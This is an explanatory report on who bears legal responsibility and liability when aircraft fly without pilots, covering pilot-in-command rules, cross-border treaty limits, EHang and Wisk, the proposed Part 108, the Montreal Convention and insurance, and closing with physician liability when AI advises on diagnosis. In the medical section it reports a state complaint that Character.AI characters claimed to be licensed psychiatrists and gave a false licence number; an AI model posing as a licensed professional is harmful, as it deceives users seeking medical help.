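The basic US rule is *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. A pilot with smoke in the cabin can descend at once, for example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can then ask for a written report.

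This rule gives the same person both the responsibility and the authority. It is fair to hold pilots responsible for a bad decision if they were at the controls and nobody could overrule them. It is less fair for someone on the ground, who would still be responsible for the flight if the data link failed but could no longer control it.

Section 91.3 does not specify where the pilot in command must sit. The FAA already uses the term "remote pilot in command" for a person who flies a small drone from the ground. The section by itself therefore does not prohibit an empty cockpit, but it requires a person in command.

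For airlines, eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* divides responsibility among three parties. The airline is responsible for operational control, which broadly means deciding whether a flight starts, continues or ends. The pilot in command and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for planning and releasing the flight. During the flight, the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft.

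The dispatcher is the closest thing in today's airline rules to a remote supervisor. Dispatchers monitor each flight, pass on safety information and can cancel or replan a flight that cannot continue safely. If a dispatcher learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision, they must tell the pilot and find out what the pilot has decided. They may take whatever action they think necessary only if they cannot reach the pilot. A remote supervisor of a pilotless aircraft would be in that position on every flight, since there would be no pilot to ask.

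At US charter airlines, the director of operations may delegate the job of diverting or ending a flight but not the responsibility for it. The drafters had human deputies in mind, but under the same approach a program could choose the diversion airport while a named person remained responsible for the choice.

International rules are similar. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Those standards make the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air even when someone else is handling the controls. By the same reasoning, switching on the autopilot does not transfer responsibility to its manufacturer.

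### Two pilots on an airliner, one on a smaller aircraft

Section 121.385 of the eCFR requires US airlines to use at least two pilots and to name one as pilot in command and the other as second in command. EU rules also require two pilots on airliners. ICAO requires at least the crew listed in the aircraft's flight manual, but does not set one number for every airliner.

The US rules also seem to prohibit eMCO, where one pilot rests while the other flies alone. Pilots may leave their seats to use the toilet, but they may rest only if another qualified pilot relieves them, so long-haul flights carry extra pilots. The remaining pilot cannot fill both roles, because section 121.385 does not let one person meet a requirement for two licensed functions. The FAA would have to change these rules to allow eMCO, even if manufacturers produced the safety evidence that EASA's study found lacking.

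The aircraft's own certificate is another obstacle, because an airline may not fly with fewer crew than the certificate or flight manual requires, even if the general minimum is lower. According to US regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the factors the FAA considers when it sets the crew requirement for a new airliner include the communications and navigation workload and how far automation can contain a failure without action from the crew.

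The list also includes the incapacitation of a crew member, but only "whenever the applicable operating rule requires" at least two pilots. If the FAA repealed the two-pilot rule without changing this wording, the list would no longer cover incapacitation on aircraft flown by a single pilot, where it matters most, so regulators would have to rewrite both rules together.

Smaller commercial aircraft already fly with one pilot. eCFR's *§ 135.99 Composition of flight crew* requires a second in command only on aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. On smaller aircraft flying by instruments, section 135.105 lets an operator use an approved autopilot instead of a second pilot. US law has therefore for decades allowed a machine to replace the co-pilot on flights with no more than nine passengers, but it has not allowed one to replace the only pilot.

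Wisk's planned air taxi would need a way to satisfy the requirement for a pilot in command. The two-pilot rule is probably not an obstacle, because the aircraft has four passenger seats.

### What a pilot can lose

The FAA can fine pilots, or suspend or revoke their licences, even if nobody is hurt. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots flew an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers about 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. They were using their laptops while the autopilot flew, and controllers could not reach them for more than an hour. They turned back and landed safely. Six days after the flight, the FAA revoked both pilots' licences, partly for careless and reckless operation.

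The autopilot had not malfunctioned. The pilots lost their licences because they had stopped monitoring it. They had the training, the controls and plenty of time, but for more than an hour neither was an effective backup because neither was aware of the flight. Having a second pilot did not help because the same thing had distracted both. Airline rules now prohibit pilots from using a laptop at their station unless it is for flying the aircraft or for certain work and safety messages.

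Pilots can also face prosecution, although this is rare in the United States unless they have been drinking or have falsified records. In 2007, a Garuda Indonesia captain landed a Boeing 737 at Yogyakarta much too fast, despite repeated automatic warnings and the co-pilot's call to abandon the landing. The aircraft ran off the runway and 21 people died. The automatic warnings were correct, and prosecutors faulted the captain for ignoring them. An Indonesian court sentenced him to two years in prison for negligence in 2009, but a higher court overturned the conviction.

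These two cases suggest that a pilot can get into trouble both for trusting automation too much and for overriding it. They also show that regulators and courts can put pressure on whoever is in charge by threatening their licence or liberty, which they cannot do with software. Regulators can still act against the company or the design, as they did in 2019 when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes involving its automatic flight controls. But grounding a fleet is so drastic that they may hesitate to do it over a lapse like the one near Minneapolis.

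### Crossing a border

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over a country "without special authorisation by that State" (Fiallos Pazmino, 2019, *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems*). It also requires countries to control such flights so that they do not endanger other civil aircraft.

An airline that wanted to fly a pilotless aircraft from Paris to Rome over Switzerland would need special permission from France, Switzerland and Italy, and any of the three could block that route. A scheduled service, with or without a pilot, also needs permission under Article 6 of the treaty (text in the Philippine Judiciary E-Library). Countries routinely grant Article 6 permission through agreements with one another, but they have no comparable routine for passenger flights without pilots.

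"Without a pilot" could mean that nobody is flying the aircraft, or only that nobody on board is. The wording comes almost unchanged from a 1929 amendment to an earlier treaty, so its drafters were not thinking of data links or AI. In 2004, ICAO's member states endorsed the broader definition, under which an aircraft is pilotless if it has no pilot in command on board, whether it is flown remotely or is programmed and fully autonomous.

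A remotely piloted aircraft can therefore have a human backup and still be "pilotless" under the treaty. Article 8 does not apply if an autopilot flies an airliner from take-off to landing while a pilot on board watches.

In 2016, ICAO asked its members about requests to fly civil unmanned aircraft from abroad. According to Fiallos Pazmino, 26 of the 61 countries that replied had received at least one in the previous two years, and countries approved about 80% of the requests. That suggests Article 8 is not much of an obstacle for drones, but it is weak evidence about pilotless airliners.

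Article 8 also gives passengers little protection, because its safety duty concerns danger to other civil aircraft. Passengers have to rely on national rules about design, maintenance and operation.

### EHang's flights in China

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) approved EHang's aircraft in stages. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been “five years away*, reports that it approved the design in October 2023 and production in 2024, and issued operator certificates for two companies in March 2025. One of the two is Hey Airlines, which EHang set up with a state body in the city of Hefei, according to 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*. (An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically.)

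The operator certificates allow an aircraft only to carry one passenger, hover and circle inside a set zone, and return to the pad it left from. These limits reduce how much can go wrong, since the aircraft never has to find a distant landing site or cross a city. As a result, the flights also provide little evidence of whether the aircraft could safely work as a taxi.

A ground operations centre supervises the flights over a 5G link. Its staff could end a flight early if the weather worsened, but could probably do little about a sudden failure just above the pad.

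The approvals place responsibility mainly on a company. China's regulations on unmanned aircraft, in force since January 2024, require an organisation flying an aircraft of this size to hold an operating certificate. The regulator can withhold the certificate if the organisation's staff or safety management are inadequate. Moran reports that EHang spent the year after March 2025 working with the CAAC on training and certifying ground crew, so individual qualifications still matter. It is less clear which person at the centre, if any, has the responsibility of a pilot in command.

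Reports conflict on whether the public can buy tickets. On 12 March 2026, EHang told investors that sales would start that month in Guangzhou and Hefei, at 299 yuan (about $41) a flight. Moran wrote in July that the aircraft were already "selling sightseeing tickets". But in late August, 吴 (2026) reported in a Chinese newspaper article, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, that the Hefei site had still been in trial operation in mid-July, without approval to sell tickets to the public. EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, then confirmed that approval for commercial flights in Hefei had been delayed. The later account is more convincing because it draws on a site visit and on an admission against the company's interest.

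Hu blamed the delay on a serious accident in late June involving a piloted light aircraft. The accident had no direct connection to EHang, but Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) reports that regulators then became more cautious about low-altitude flying in general. EHang withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for 2026, having earned 104 million in the first half. A company can evidently hold every certificate for its aircraft and operations and still lack permission to do business.

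A modest number of people have flown. By September, EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, according to one of its executives. If the trial there ran for about a year and a half and each flight carried one person, that is roughly nine people a day. Passengers rated the flights 4.94 out of 5 on average, but that average leaves out people who would never board such an aircraft. The figures show that some people will take a short pilotless flight over a park, but not what share of the public would or how many would pay.

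Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports that EHang's aircraft has made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, but that is a count of flights, not of paying passengers.

A record of 100,000 flights is also too short to show that the aircraft is as safe as an airliner. If it had a fatal crash on 1 flight in 33,000 on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100,000 flights without one, so a perfect record would not firmly rule out a risk that high. Airlines have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. To demonstrate a similar rate from its record alone, EHang would need millions of flights that resemble the journeys it wants to sell.

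### Wisk's remote supervisors

Wisk plans a more ambitious service in the United States. Its air taxis would fly between different places, with one supervisor for every three aircraft. Wisk cannot start commercial service because it does not yet have a US type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design.

The simplest way to fit Wisk into existing law would be to make the supervisor the pilot in command of all three aircraft. Section 91.3 does not expressly forbid this. But suppose one aircraft has a battery fault while another needs a new landing site because of fog. The supervisor would be directly responsible for both flights and might have time for only one. If the data link to one aircraft also dropped, the supervisor would still be responsible for a flight they could no longer control.

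Wisk could call in a second supervisor as soon as one aircraft had a problem. That would give each emergency one person's full attention, but the newcomer would need time to understand the situation, much like a pilot who has just woken up. Alternatively, the FAA could make the company responsible for the flight and the supervisor responsible only for following the company's procedures. This would be fairer to the supervisor, but it would break with the principle that a single person has final authority.

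Recent rule changes do not settle whether an aircraft can carry passengers without a pilot on board. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* states that the agency has finished updating its regulations so that "powered-lift" aircraft, which can take off vertically and then cruise on wings, can operate. The main rule, from 2024, covers pilot qualifications and operating rules for these aircraft. It helps companies whose air taxis have a pilot on board, but it does not set out how Wisk could operate without one.

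### Part 108 and the responsible company

The FAA's proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, would make companies responsible. According to AirData's *Part 108*, the current rule, Part 107, covers individual remote pilots who keep a drone of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) in view, while Part 108 would cover organisations and drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). Companies that want to fly beyond sight now need waivers for specific cases. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the new rule should make these waivers unnecessary for routine flights.

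Under the proposal, a company would need a permit or, for riskier operations, a certificate. It would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators to watch the drones and step in if necessary. None of them would need a pilot's licence. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises operators to prepare the training, safety and cybersecurity programmes they would need.

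Suppose a delivery drone hits a power line because the company failed to install a map update. Under Part 107, the FAA would look first at the remote pilot's conduct and could suspend the pilot's licence. Under Part 108, it would look at why the company missed the update and could act against the company's permit. Focusing on the company makes sense if the drone flies itself, because the company chooses the software, the maintenance and the number of drones each employee watches.

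Replacing licensed pilots with unlicensed flight coordinators also has a drawback. A licensed pilot can refuse an unsafe flight and cite a legal duty that the employer cannot remove. A coordinator without a licence has less to lose but also less authority to refuse. The FAA would have to rely more on inspecting companies and less on thousands of individuals whose careers depend on following the rules.

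The proposed Part 108 would allow uses such as package delivery, farming and surveying, but not passenger flights. The proposal matters to air taxis as a precedent, though perhaps not a very strong one. A delivery drone that crashes in a field may destroy only a parcel, so regulators can accept an arrangement for it that they would reject for an aircraft with four people inside.

The proposed Part 108 rule would affect pilots of ordinary aircraft. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This right-of-way provision was contentious enough that the FAA reopened public comments on it in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,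 later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other.

Part 108 is still not in force. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, almost a year late. An earlier executive order gave it until April 2026 to issue a final rule. The FAA sent one to the White House for review on 10 July, but Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not public. The review was still under way when Ryan reported on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress. The final rule may divide responsibility differently from the proposal.

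### What recent flights did without a pilot

Several aircraft made news in 2026 for flying themselves, but most had a pilot on board.

| Aircraft | Who was on board | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Joby's modified Cessna Caravan | A safety pilot | Crossed the United States while an operator on the ground monitored it |
| Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravan | A safety pilot | Flew at Albuquerque airport with a remote pilot in California |
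| Elroy Air's Chaparral | Nobody | Carried out cargo demonstrations in Louisiana |
| Embraer's E195-E2 airliner | The normal crew | Received certification for automatic take-off |

Joby's flight in September attracted the most attention. Szondy (2026), in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*, called it "fully autonomous" and put the distance at 3,199 miles. The article's summary mentioned a human pilot on board, but its headline did not. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports Joby's statement that the safety pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. The pilot was still there to take over, so the flight was not fully autonomous.

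The crossing is good evidence that the system can handle a long journey in ordinary conditions. But at a Caravan's usual speed, it amounts to only about 15 to 20 hours of flying. A system could easily fly that long without help and still fail far too often to carry passengers without a pilot. It would be more useful to know how often safety pilots have had to step in over thousands of hours, and what would have happened if they had not.

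Embraer's system changes even less for the crew. Brazil's aviation regulator has certified it to perform take-offs on the E195-E2, a regional jet. In December, *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff* (Szondy, 2026) described its purpose as reducing the pilots' workload on demanding runways. The pilots remain responsible for the take-off, and airlines must carry as many of them as before.

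AIN reported on 1 December that no electric air taxi had received an FAA type certificate. A federal programme lets companies fly some missions before certification, and these have included deliveries of medicines and disaster equipment. Elroy Air's cargo flights in August were the first in the programme with nobody on board. Starting with cargo makes sense because a crash would endanger fewer people and because the public has long been more willing to accept pilotless aircraft that carry no passengers. Joby's air taxi, which is awaiting certification, has a seat for a pilot.

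## Who pays when an aircraft with no pilot crashes?

If a passenger dies in a crash on an international flight, the airline must pay roughly the first $200,000 of the family's loss, with or without a pilot on board and even if nobody was careless. It can avoid paying more by proving that it was not negligent. A pilot's negligence counts as the airline's own, so an airline with no pilots would probably find this easier to prove, and more families would have to sue the manufacturer for the rest.

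These rules come from the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on international air travel. Scott and Hartmann's *Civil regulation of autonomous unmanned aircraft systems in Europe* counts 139 countries as parties to it.

### A guaranteed sum and the rest

Article 17 of the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable if an accident on board, or while passengers are getting on or off, kills or injures a passenger. The family does not have to prove fault. Deka Chambers' *The Montreal Convention* (2021), a briefing by barristers, calls this "qualified strict liability".

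The qualification is in Article 21, which sets a fixed sum. Up to that sum, the airline cannot exclude or limit its liability, although a court can reduce the payment if the passenger's negligence contributed to the harm. According to the treaty text published by the Parliament of Australia, the airline is not liable for damages above that sum if it proves either that the harm did not result from negligence or another wrongful act by the airline, its staff or its agents, or that a third party alone was to blame.

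The sum has been 151,880 special drawing rights since December 2024. A special drawing right is a unit of account created by the International Monetary Fund, and its value depends on several major currencies. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* put this at about $202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate.

The liability amount is a threshold rather than a cap. The airline association IATA (2024) correctly states in a ticket notice that there are no financial limits for death or injury, but the airline may not always have to pay the whole loss.

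Not everyone agrees that the Montreal Convention works for aircraft without pilots. Kazakhstan's paper for ICAO's assembly, *Harmonization of Aviation Liability Laws in the Era of Autonomous Flight* (2025), argues that terms such as "carrier" and "accident" may not fit software-directed flights, and proposes a new treaty or protocol. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms in England and Wales, found nothing in Article 17 that requires a pilot, and would treat the aircraft's operator as the carrier (*Aviation autonomy*, 2024 consultation paper). *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999* (Stovold and Wilson, 2026) likewise points out that the treaty regulates the carrier, not the technology.

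The Law Commission's reading is more convincing, because some company still sells the ticket and flies the route, whoever wrote the software. If one company sells the ticket and another flies the aircraft, the treaty makes both liable. Kazakhstan's argument is stronger on how the airline, manufacturer and software developer should share the cost of compensation, which the treaty leaves to national law. But ICAO did not take up the proposal, and Stovold and Wilson see no sign that it will before its next ordinary assembly in 2028.

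### A crash caused by software

Suppose a pilotless airliner crashes on the way from Paris to Rome because of a defect in its flight software. One passenger's family loses $2 million, mostly the passenger's future earnings. The airline had maintained the aircraft properly, installed every update and received no warning of the defect.

The family recovers $202,500 from the airline without having to prove fault. The airline then proves that it was not negligent, so the family has to seek the remaining $1,797,500 from the manufacturer.

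Now suppose the software worked but a pilot carelessly descended too early. Because the pilot was an employee, the airline cannot prove that its staff were not negligent, so it owes the full $2 million.

| Cause of the crash | Airline owes | Family must seek from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective software, careful airline | $202,500 | $1,797,500 |
| Defective software, but the airline had neglected to install the update that fixed it | $2,000,000 | Nothing |
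| Negligent pilot | $2,000,000 | Nothing |

The family of the passenger on the pilotless flight may receive the same total compensation, but it also has to sue the manufacturer, perhaps in another country, and prove that the product was defective. The treaty often lets a family sue the airline in the passenger's home country, but it doesn't give them that right against a manufacturer.

The manufacturer may end up paying even when the airline owes all the compensation, because Article 37 preserves the airline's right to recover its money from others. The airline and its insurer then have to claim the money from the manufacturer, while the family already has its compensation.

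Families may have to choose whom to sue before they know what went wrong. The right to claim against the airline expires after two years, and an investigation can take longer. Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crash more than three and a half years later. A cautious family would therefore sue both the airline and the manufacturer early.

### Is full compensation harder to get without a pilot?

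Removing the pilot probably helps the airline's defence. When software fails today, the pilots have to respond, and the airline has to show that they did so competently. Investigators of the first 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia, found problems with maintenance and the crew's response as well as with Boeing's design. An airline without pilots has fewer employees whose mistakes could defeat its defence. It can also argue that it reasonably relied on a design the regulator had approved, since it had no practical way to inspect the code.

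The airline still chooses the aircraft, maintains it and decides whether to fly in bad weather. It could be negligent if, for example, it kept flying an aircraft after several unexplained dives or gave one supervisor too many aircraft to watch. Remote supervisors are normally the airline's employees or agents, so it would be liable for their carelessness much as it is for a pilot's.

An airline's liability can depend on whether it can prove that it was careful. Law Times' *Litigation among few such cases tried under Montreal Convention, says lawyer* covers a Canadian case against Ukraine International Airlines, whose aircraft Iranian missiles shot down near Tehran in January 2020. Although the airline did not fire the missiles, it could not prove that it had been careful in deciding to let the flight leave, so Article 21 did not limit its liability. By the same reasoning, an airline could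 not limit its liability just by pointing to a defect in someone else's software. It would have to show that its own decisions had been careful.

An unexplained crash may also be bad for the airline. If the aircraft relied on machine learning, experts might be unable to tell why it turned towards a hill, and the airline would then find it harder to rule out its own maintenance as the cause. In a negligence claim against the manufacturer, the same uncertainty would hurt the family, which has to prove what the manufacturer did wrong.

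Flying without crew also creates risks other than a crash. Courts have counted a sexual assault by another passenger as an "accident", and the Law Commission expects that such incidents may become more common when no crew are on board. A victim or their family could argue that the airline was negligent to leave strangers together unsupervised.

Regulators could also narrow the gap. The Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), favours making the operator legally responsible for the overall safety of an autonomous flight. If a rule required operators to use aircraft that can avoid collisions, a collision might show that the operator had broken the rule, however careful its staff had been. Article 21 covers any "wrongful act or omission" as well as negligence, so a court might reject the airline's defence. This is uncertain because breaking an aviation safety rule does not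 automatically make a company liable for damages.

The problem largely disappears if the manufacturer runs the airline itself, because carelessness in writing the software would then be the carrier's own negligence. A manufacturer could avoid this by running the flights through a separate company, so passengers' rights may depend on a corporate structure they know nothing about.

### Domestic flights

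The first air taxis without pilots will probably fly within one country, and the Montreal Convention covers such flights only if they are part of an international journey. The UK and the EU have extended its passenger rules to their airlines' domestic flights. A family in London would therefore be entitled to the same guaranteed sum after a domestic crash as after an international one.

The United States has no equivalent guarantee. Families sue under state law and generally have to prove that the airline was negligent or that a product was defective. If a Wisk air taxi crashed on a short flight in California, the passengers' families would not be guaranteed the first $202,500, and they could not use a pilot's mistake to prove negligence.

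The crash itself might help claimants prove negligence. Courts can infer negligence when an accident would not normally happen without it and the defendant offers no innocent explanation. The Law Commission describes a Caribbean case in which judges in London applied this principle to an airline whose small aircraft had crashed. It thinks courts could draw a similar inference against manufacturers, though the chain of causes may be more complicated.

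### People on the ground

Someone on the ground may be better protected than a passenger. Section 76 of the UK's *Civil Aviation Act 1982* makes an aircraft's owner liable for injury or damage on the ground without proof of negligence. If a pilotless air taxi crashed into a London garden and injured the gardener, the owner would owe the gardener the whole loss, even if only the manufacturer was at fault. A passenger in the same air taxi could recover the whole loss from the operator only if the operator failed to prove its defence.

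Liability for a leased aircraft moves from the owner to the company renting it if the lease lasts more than 14 days and the owner employs none of the crew. An aircraft with no crew would always meet the second condition, even if the owner had agreed to run the flights. In 2024 the Law Commission provisionally proposed that liability for an uncrewed aircraft should move only if the lease also makes that company responsible for operating it.

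A few US states make an aircraft's owner strictly liable for damage on the ground, but most require proof of negligence. The 1952 Rome Convention covers ground damage by foreign aircraft, but neither the UK nor the United States has joined it.

### Suing an aircraft manufacturer in the United States

Product liability is strict in most US states, so a claim usually depends on whether the product was defective. To decide whether a design was defective, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. After a pilotless crash, a victim's family might argue that the same aircraft with a pilot would have been safer. The manufacturer would reply that pilots also cause crashes, and the court would need evidence on whether a human backup adds safety.

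Software that learns from data makes a defect harder to prove. The Law Commission discusses a self-driving car that hits a lamppost, which may have malfunctioned or may have swerved correctly to avoid a pedestrian. An expert might be able to trace the reason in conventional software, but might not with machine learning. A flight recorder would show what the aircraft did, but not necessarily why its software did it.

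Another gap in UK law concerns software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it is doubtful whether software delivered online counts as a product. The EU's new product liability directive expressly includes software. The Law Commission concludes in its final report that the strict rules for airlines and owners will keep working, but it warns in an impact assessment (Law Commission, 2026) that the ways of assigning liability "may prove inadequate" for highly automated aircraft. The software gap helps to explain this apparent conflict, because the weakness is mainly in claims against manufacturers. The commission began a wider review of product liability in 2025.

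An aircraft's age can also block a US claim. US Congress' *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* protects manufacturers of smaller aircraft from most accident claims after a time limit. According to AVweb's *GARA*, the limit is 18 years from the first delivery, and a replacement part starts a new 18-year period for that part. The law covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying a scheduled passenger service when they crashed.

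Suppose a company fits a self-flying system to a 25-year-old Cessna and uses it for charter flights. The families of passengers killed in a crash probably cannot sue Cessna if an original wing part fails, but they can sue the new system's manufacturer if that system fails. A software update would probably also count as a new part, but only for claims that the update caused the crash. Manufacturers' protection from lawsuits over old parts does not cover claims for people on the ground, or cases where the manufacturer misled the FAA about a relevant danger. It also protects companies only as manufacturers, so one that flies its own air taxis could still be liable as the operator.

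FAA approval is not a complete defence. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive*, which arose from the fatal crash of a small Cessna, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that FAA approval of a design does not by itself prevent a claim under state law. A manufacturer can still argue that federal rules made it impossible to use the safer design. In 2018 the same court rejected that argument from the engine's manufacturer because the company could have asked the FAA to approve a change. A jury may still treat approval as evidence that a company was careful.

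### What Boeing paid for the 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes are the best-documented example of a manufacturer paying for automation that pilots could not overcome. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but in October 2018 and March 2019 a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Both aircraft had two pilots, but neither crew regained control, and 346 people died.

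Boeing accepted liability and settled nearly all the families' claims, mostly on confidential terms. Only two cases reached a verdict, both over the Ethiopian crash. Yamat's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (2026) reports that one jury awarded $28.45 million to Shikha Garg's family in November 2025 and another awarded $49.5 million to Samya Stumo's family in May 2026. Interest and a separate payment to Garg's husband brought her family's total to $35.85 million, according to VCPost's *Boeing to Pay Over $28 Million in First 737 MAX Lawsuit Verdict* (2025).

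The Stumo award consisted of $21 million for what Stumo suffered on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief. The total is more than 240 times the sum the Montreal Convention now guarantees. A family that can sue a wealthy manufacturer in a US court may therefore lose little if the airline proves its defence.

But the verdicts are a poor guide to an average payment, because most of the settlements are secret and juries elsewhere might award much less, if they decide such cases at all. The verdicts also came six to seven years after the crash. Because Boeing had accepted liability, the juries decided only how much it owed, not whether the automation was defective.

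A family suing over a pilotless aircraft might face a harder case. Investigators traced both 737 MAX crashes to a particular sensor and piece of conventional software. After a single crash involving machine learning, the manufacturer might deny that the system was defective. The manufacturer might also be a start-up with far less money than Boeing.

Boeing's payments were compensatory rather than punitive. The Stumo family also sought punitive damages from Boeing executives and suppliers, but the court dismissed those claims, and the family's lawyers plan to appeal (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family*, 2026). The Montreal Convention does not allow punitive damages against an airline. A criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction, and an appeals court declined to revive it in March (Miami Herald, 2026).

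### Insuring an aircraft with no track record

The Montreal Convention requires airlines to carry adequate insurance so that they can pay the compensation they owe. UK rules, written for aircraft with crews, set the minimum for airlines at 250,000 special drawing rights per passenger, or about $333,000. For an air taxi with four passengers, that is about $1.3 million. If each family lost $2 million, the total would be $8 million, and a start-up with only the minimum cover might go bankrupt before paying the rest.

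Insurers set prices partly from past accidents, and pilotless passenger aircraft have a short history. EHang's record is still too short to firmly rule out a fatal crash rate of 1 in 33,000 flights. If each crash killed one passenger and cost the insurer $2 million, the insurer would need about $60 per flight to cover claims alone, which is more than EHang's planned ticket price of about $41. If the risk were one in a million, the cost would be $2 per flight. Payouts in China might be much lower, but the example shows how much uncertainty about safety could add to the price of a ticket.

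An insurer can spread the risk of pilot error over a large fleet because one pilot's mistake does not usually make other pilots repeat it. Shared software makes the risk harder to spread, since one defect can affect every aircraft in the fleet and may cause another crash before the manufacturer fixes it. That happened with the 737 MAX, even though Boeing and the FAA had issued warnings after the first crash.

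UK law bases the minimum insurance cover for damage to third parties on an aircraft's weight, regardless of how many aircraft one supervisor is watching or whether they fly over a city. The Law Commission recommends that the government's review of these rules consider the danger of the operation, the use of one pilot for several aircraft, and insurers' access to accident data. The government has promised legislation that would let ministers set insurance requirements for new kinds of aircraft, but it has not decided what those requirements will be.

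## Why is the physician still legally responsible when AI is used?

Injured patients have no equivalent of the sum that the Montreal Convention guarantees to the families of international airline passengers. In most countries they have to prove that someone was at fault, and when a physician used AI, the person at fault is usually still the physician, for several reasons. Licensing laws allow only licensed people to diagnose and prescribe. Malpractice law compares physicians with competent colleagues, whatever the software advised. Regulators approve much medical software on the assumption that a clinician will review its output, and suppliers' contracts may leave the final decision to the doctor. These constraints are separate, so a government that relaxes one, as Utah did with licensing, leaves the others in place.

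### Who may practise medicine

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to practise it, without a licence. The state can ask a court to stop an unlicensed practitioner without showing that anyone was harmed. In May 2026 it used this power against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that some characters claimed to be licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

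Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) notes that no court had ruled against the company by late July. A win for the state would show that a company can practise medicine unlawfully through its software. But the alleged facts make this an easy case, because the character pretended to hold a licence. It is less clear how a court would treat a product that diagnoses a rash but is openly labelled as AI by its maker.

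If a licensed person uses the software, licensing law makes that person responsible for the work. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records that the AI creates. They must also tell their patients that they are using AI. A nurse whose licence does not cover diagnosing cancer therefore may not use AI to diagnose it. Texas can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each deliberate one, and regulators can suspend the licence of someone who breaks the law three times.

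Utah's Medical Licensing Board relied on the same principle when it objected to Doctronic's prescription service. In its letter, which Manatt Health quotes, the board called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners".

### One patient, four outcomes

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. She has a blood clot in her lung, which a scan would reveal. The hospital's AI reads her record and advises the physician whether to order the scan.

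| The AI's advice | The physician | What happens to the patient | Who is exposed to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan (right) | Follows it | Gets treatment in time | Nobody |
| Scan (right) | Overrides it and sends her home | Suffers serious harm | The physician, unless competent colleagues would also have sent her home |
| No scan (wrong) | Follows it and sends her home | Suffers serious harm | The physician, if competent colleagues would have ordered a scan, and perhaps the AI's maker |
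| No scan (wrong) | Overrides it and orders a scan | Gets treatment in time | Nobody |

In the first and last rows, the patient is not harmed, so she has no claim, even if the physician accepted the advice without reading it.

In the two middle rows, legal responsibility depends mainly on what a competent physician would have done, not on whether the AI was right. Suppose the woman has a swollen leg and recently had surgery, both well-known warning signs of a clot. Competent colleagues would order the scan, so a physician who skips it on the AI's advice falls below the standard of care. The advice may help explain the mistake, but it is not a defence by itself.

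Now suppose her symptoms are so vague that most physicians would send her home. A physician who does so against the AI's correct advice probably has a defence. The patient's lawyer would point to the ignored warning, but US courts commonly accept a practice that a respectable minority of physicians follow, even if it is becoming dated. That protection may not last. In *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) expect that diagnosing with AI may eventually become the standard of care, so failing to use a good system could be negligent.

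These are predictions from general principles, because courts have had little chance to apply malpractice law to AI. Juries may be more forgiving than those principles suggest, since mock jurors have tended to excuse physicians who followed an AI's unusual advice.

For now, physicians are legally safest when they do what colleagues would have done without AI and use the AI's advice to confirm that choice. This protects patients from the AI's stranger mistakes. It also wastes the AI's advice when that advice is better than ordinary practice, which is when a very accurate system could do the most good.

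The physician also faces more legal risk from missing a clot than from ordering an unnecessary scan. If the woman had no clot and the physician scanned her anyway, she would be exposed to radiation and billed for the scan, but she probably wouldn't have grounds for a lawsuit worth bringing. The law may therefore encourage physicians to overrule an AI's negative result, even when the AI is right more often than they are.

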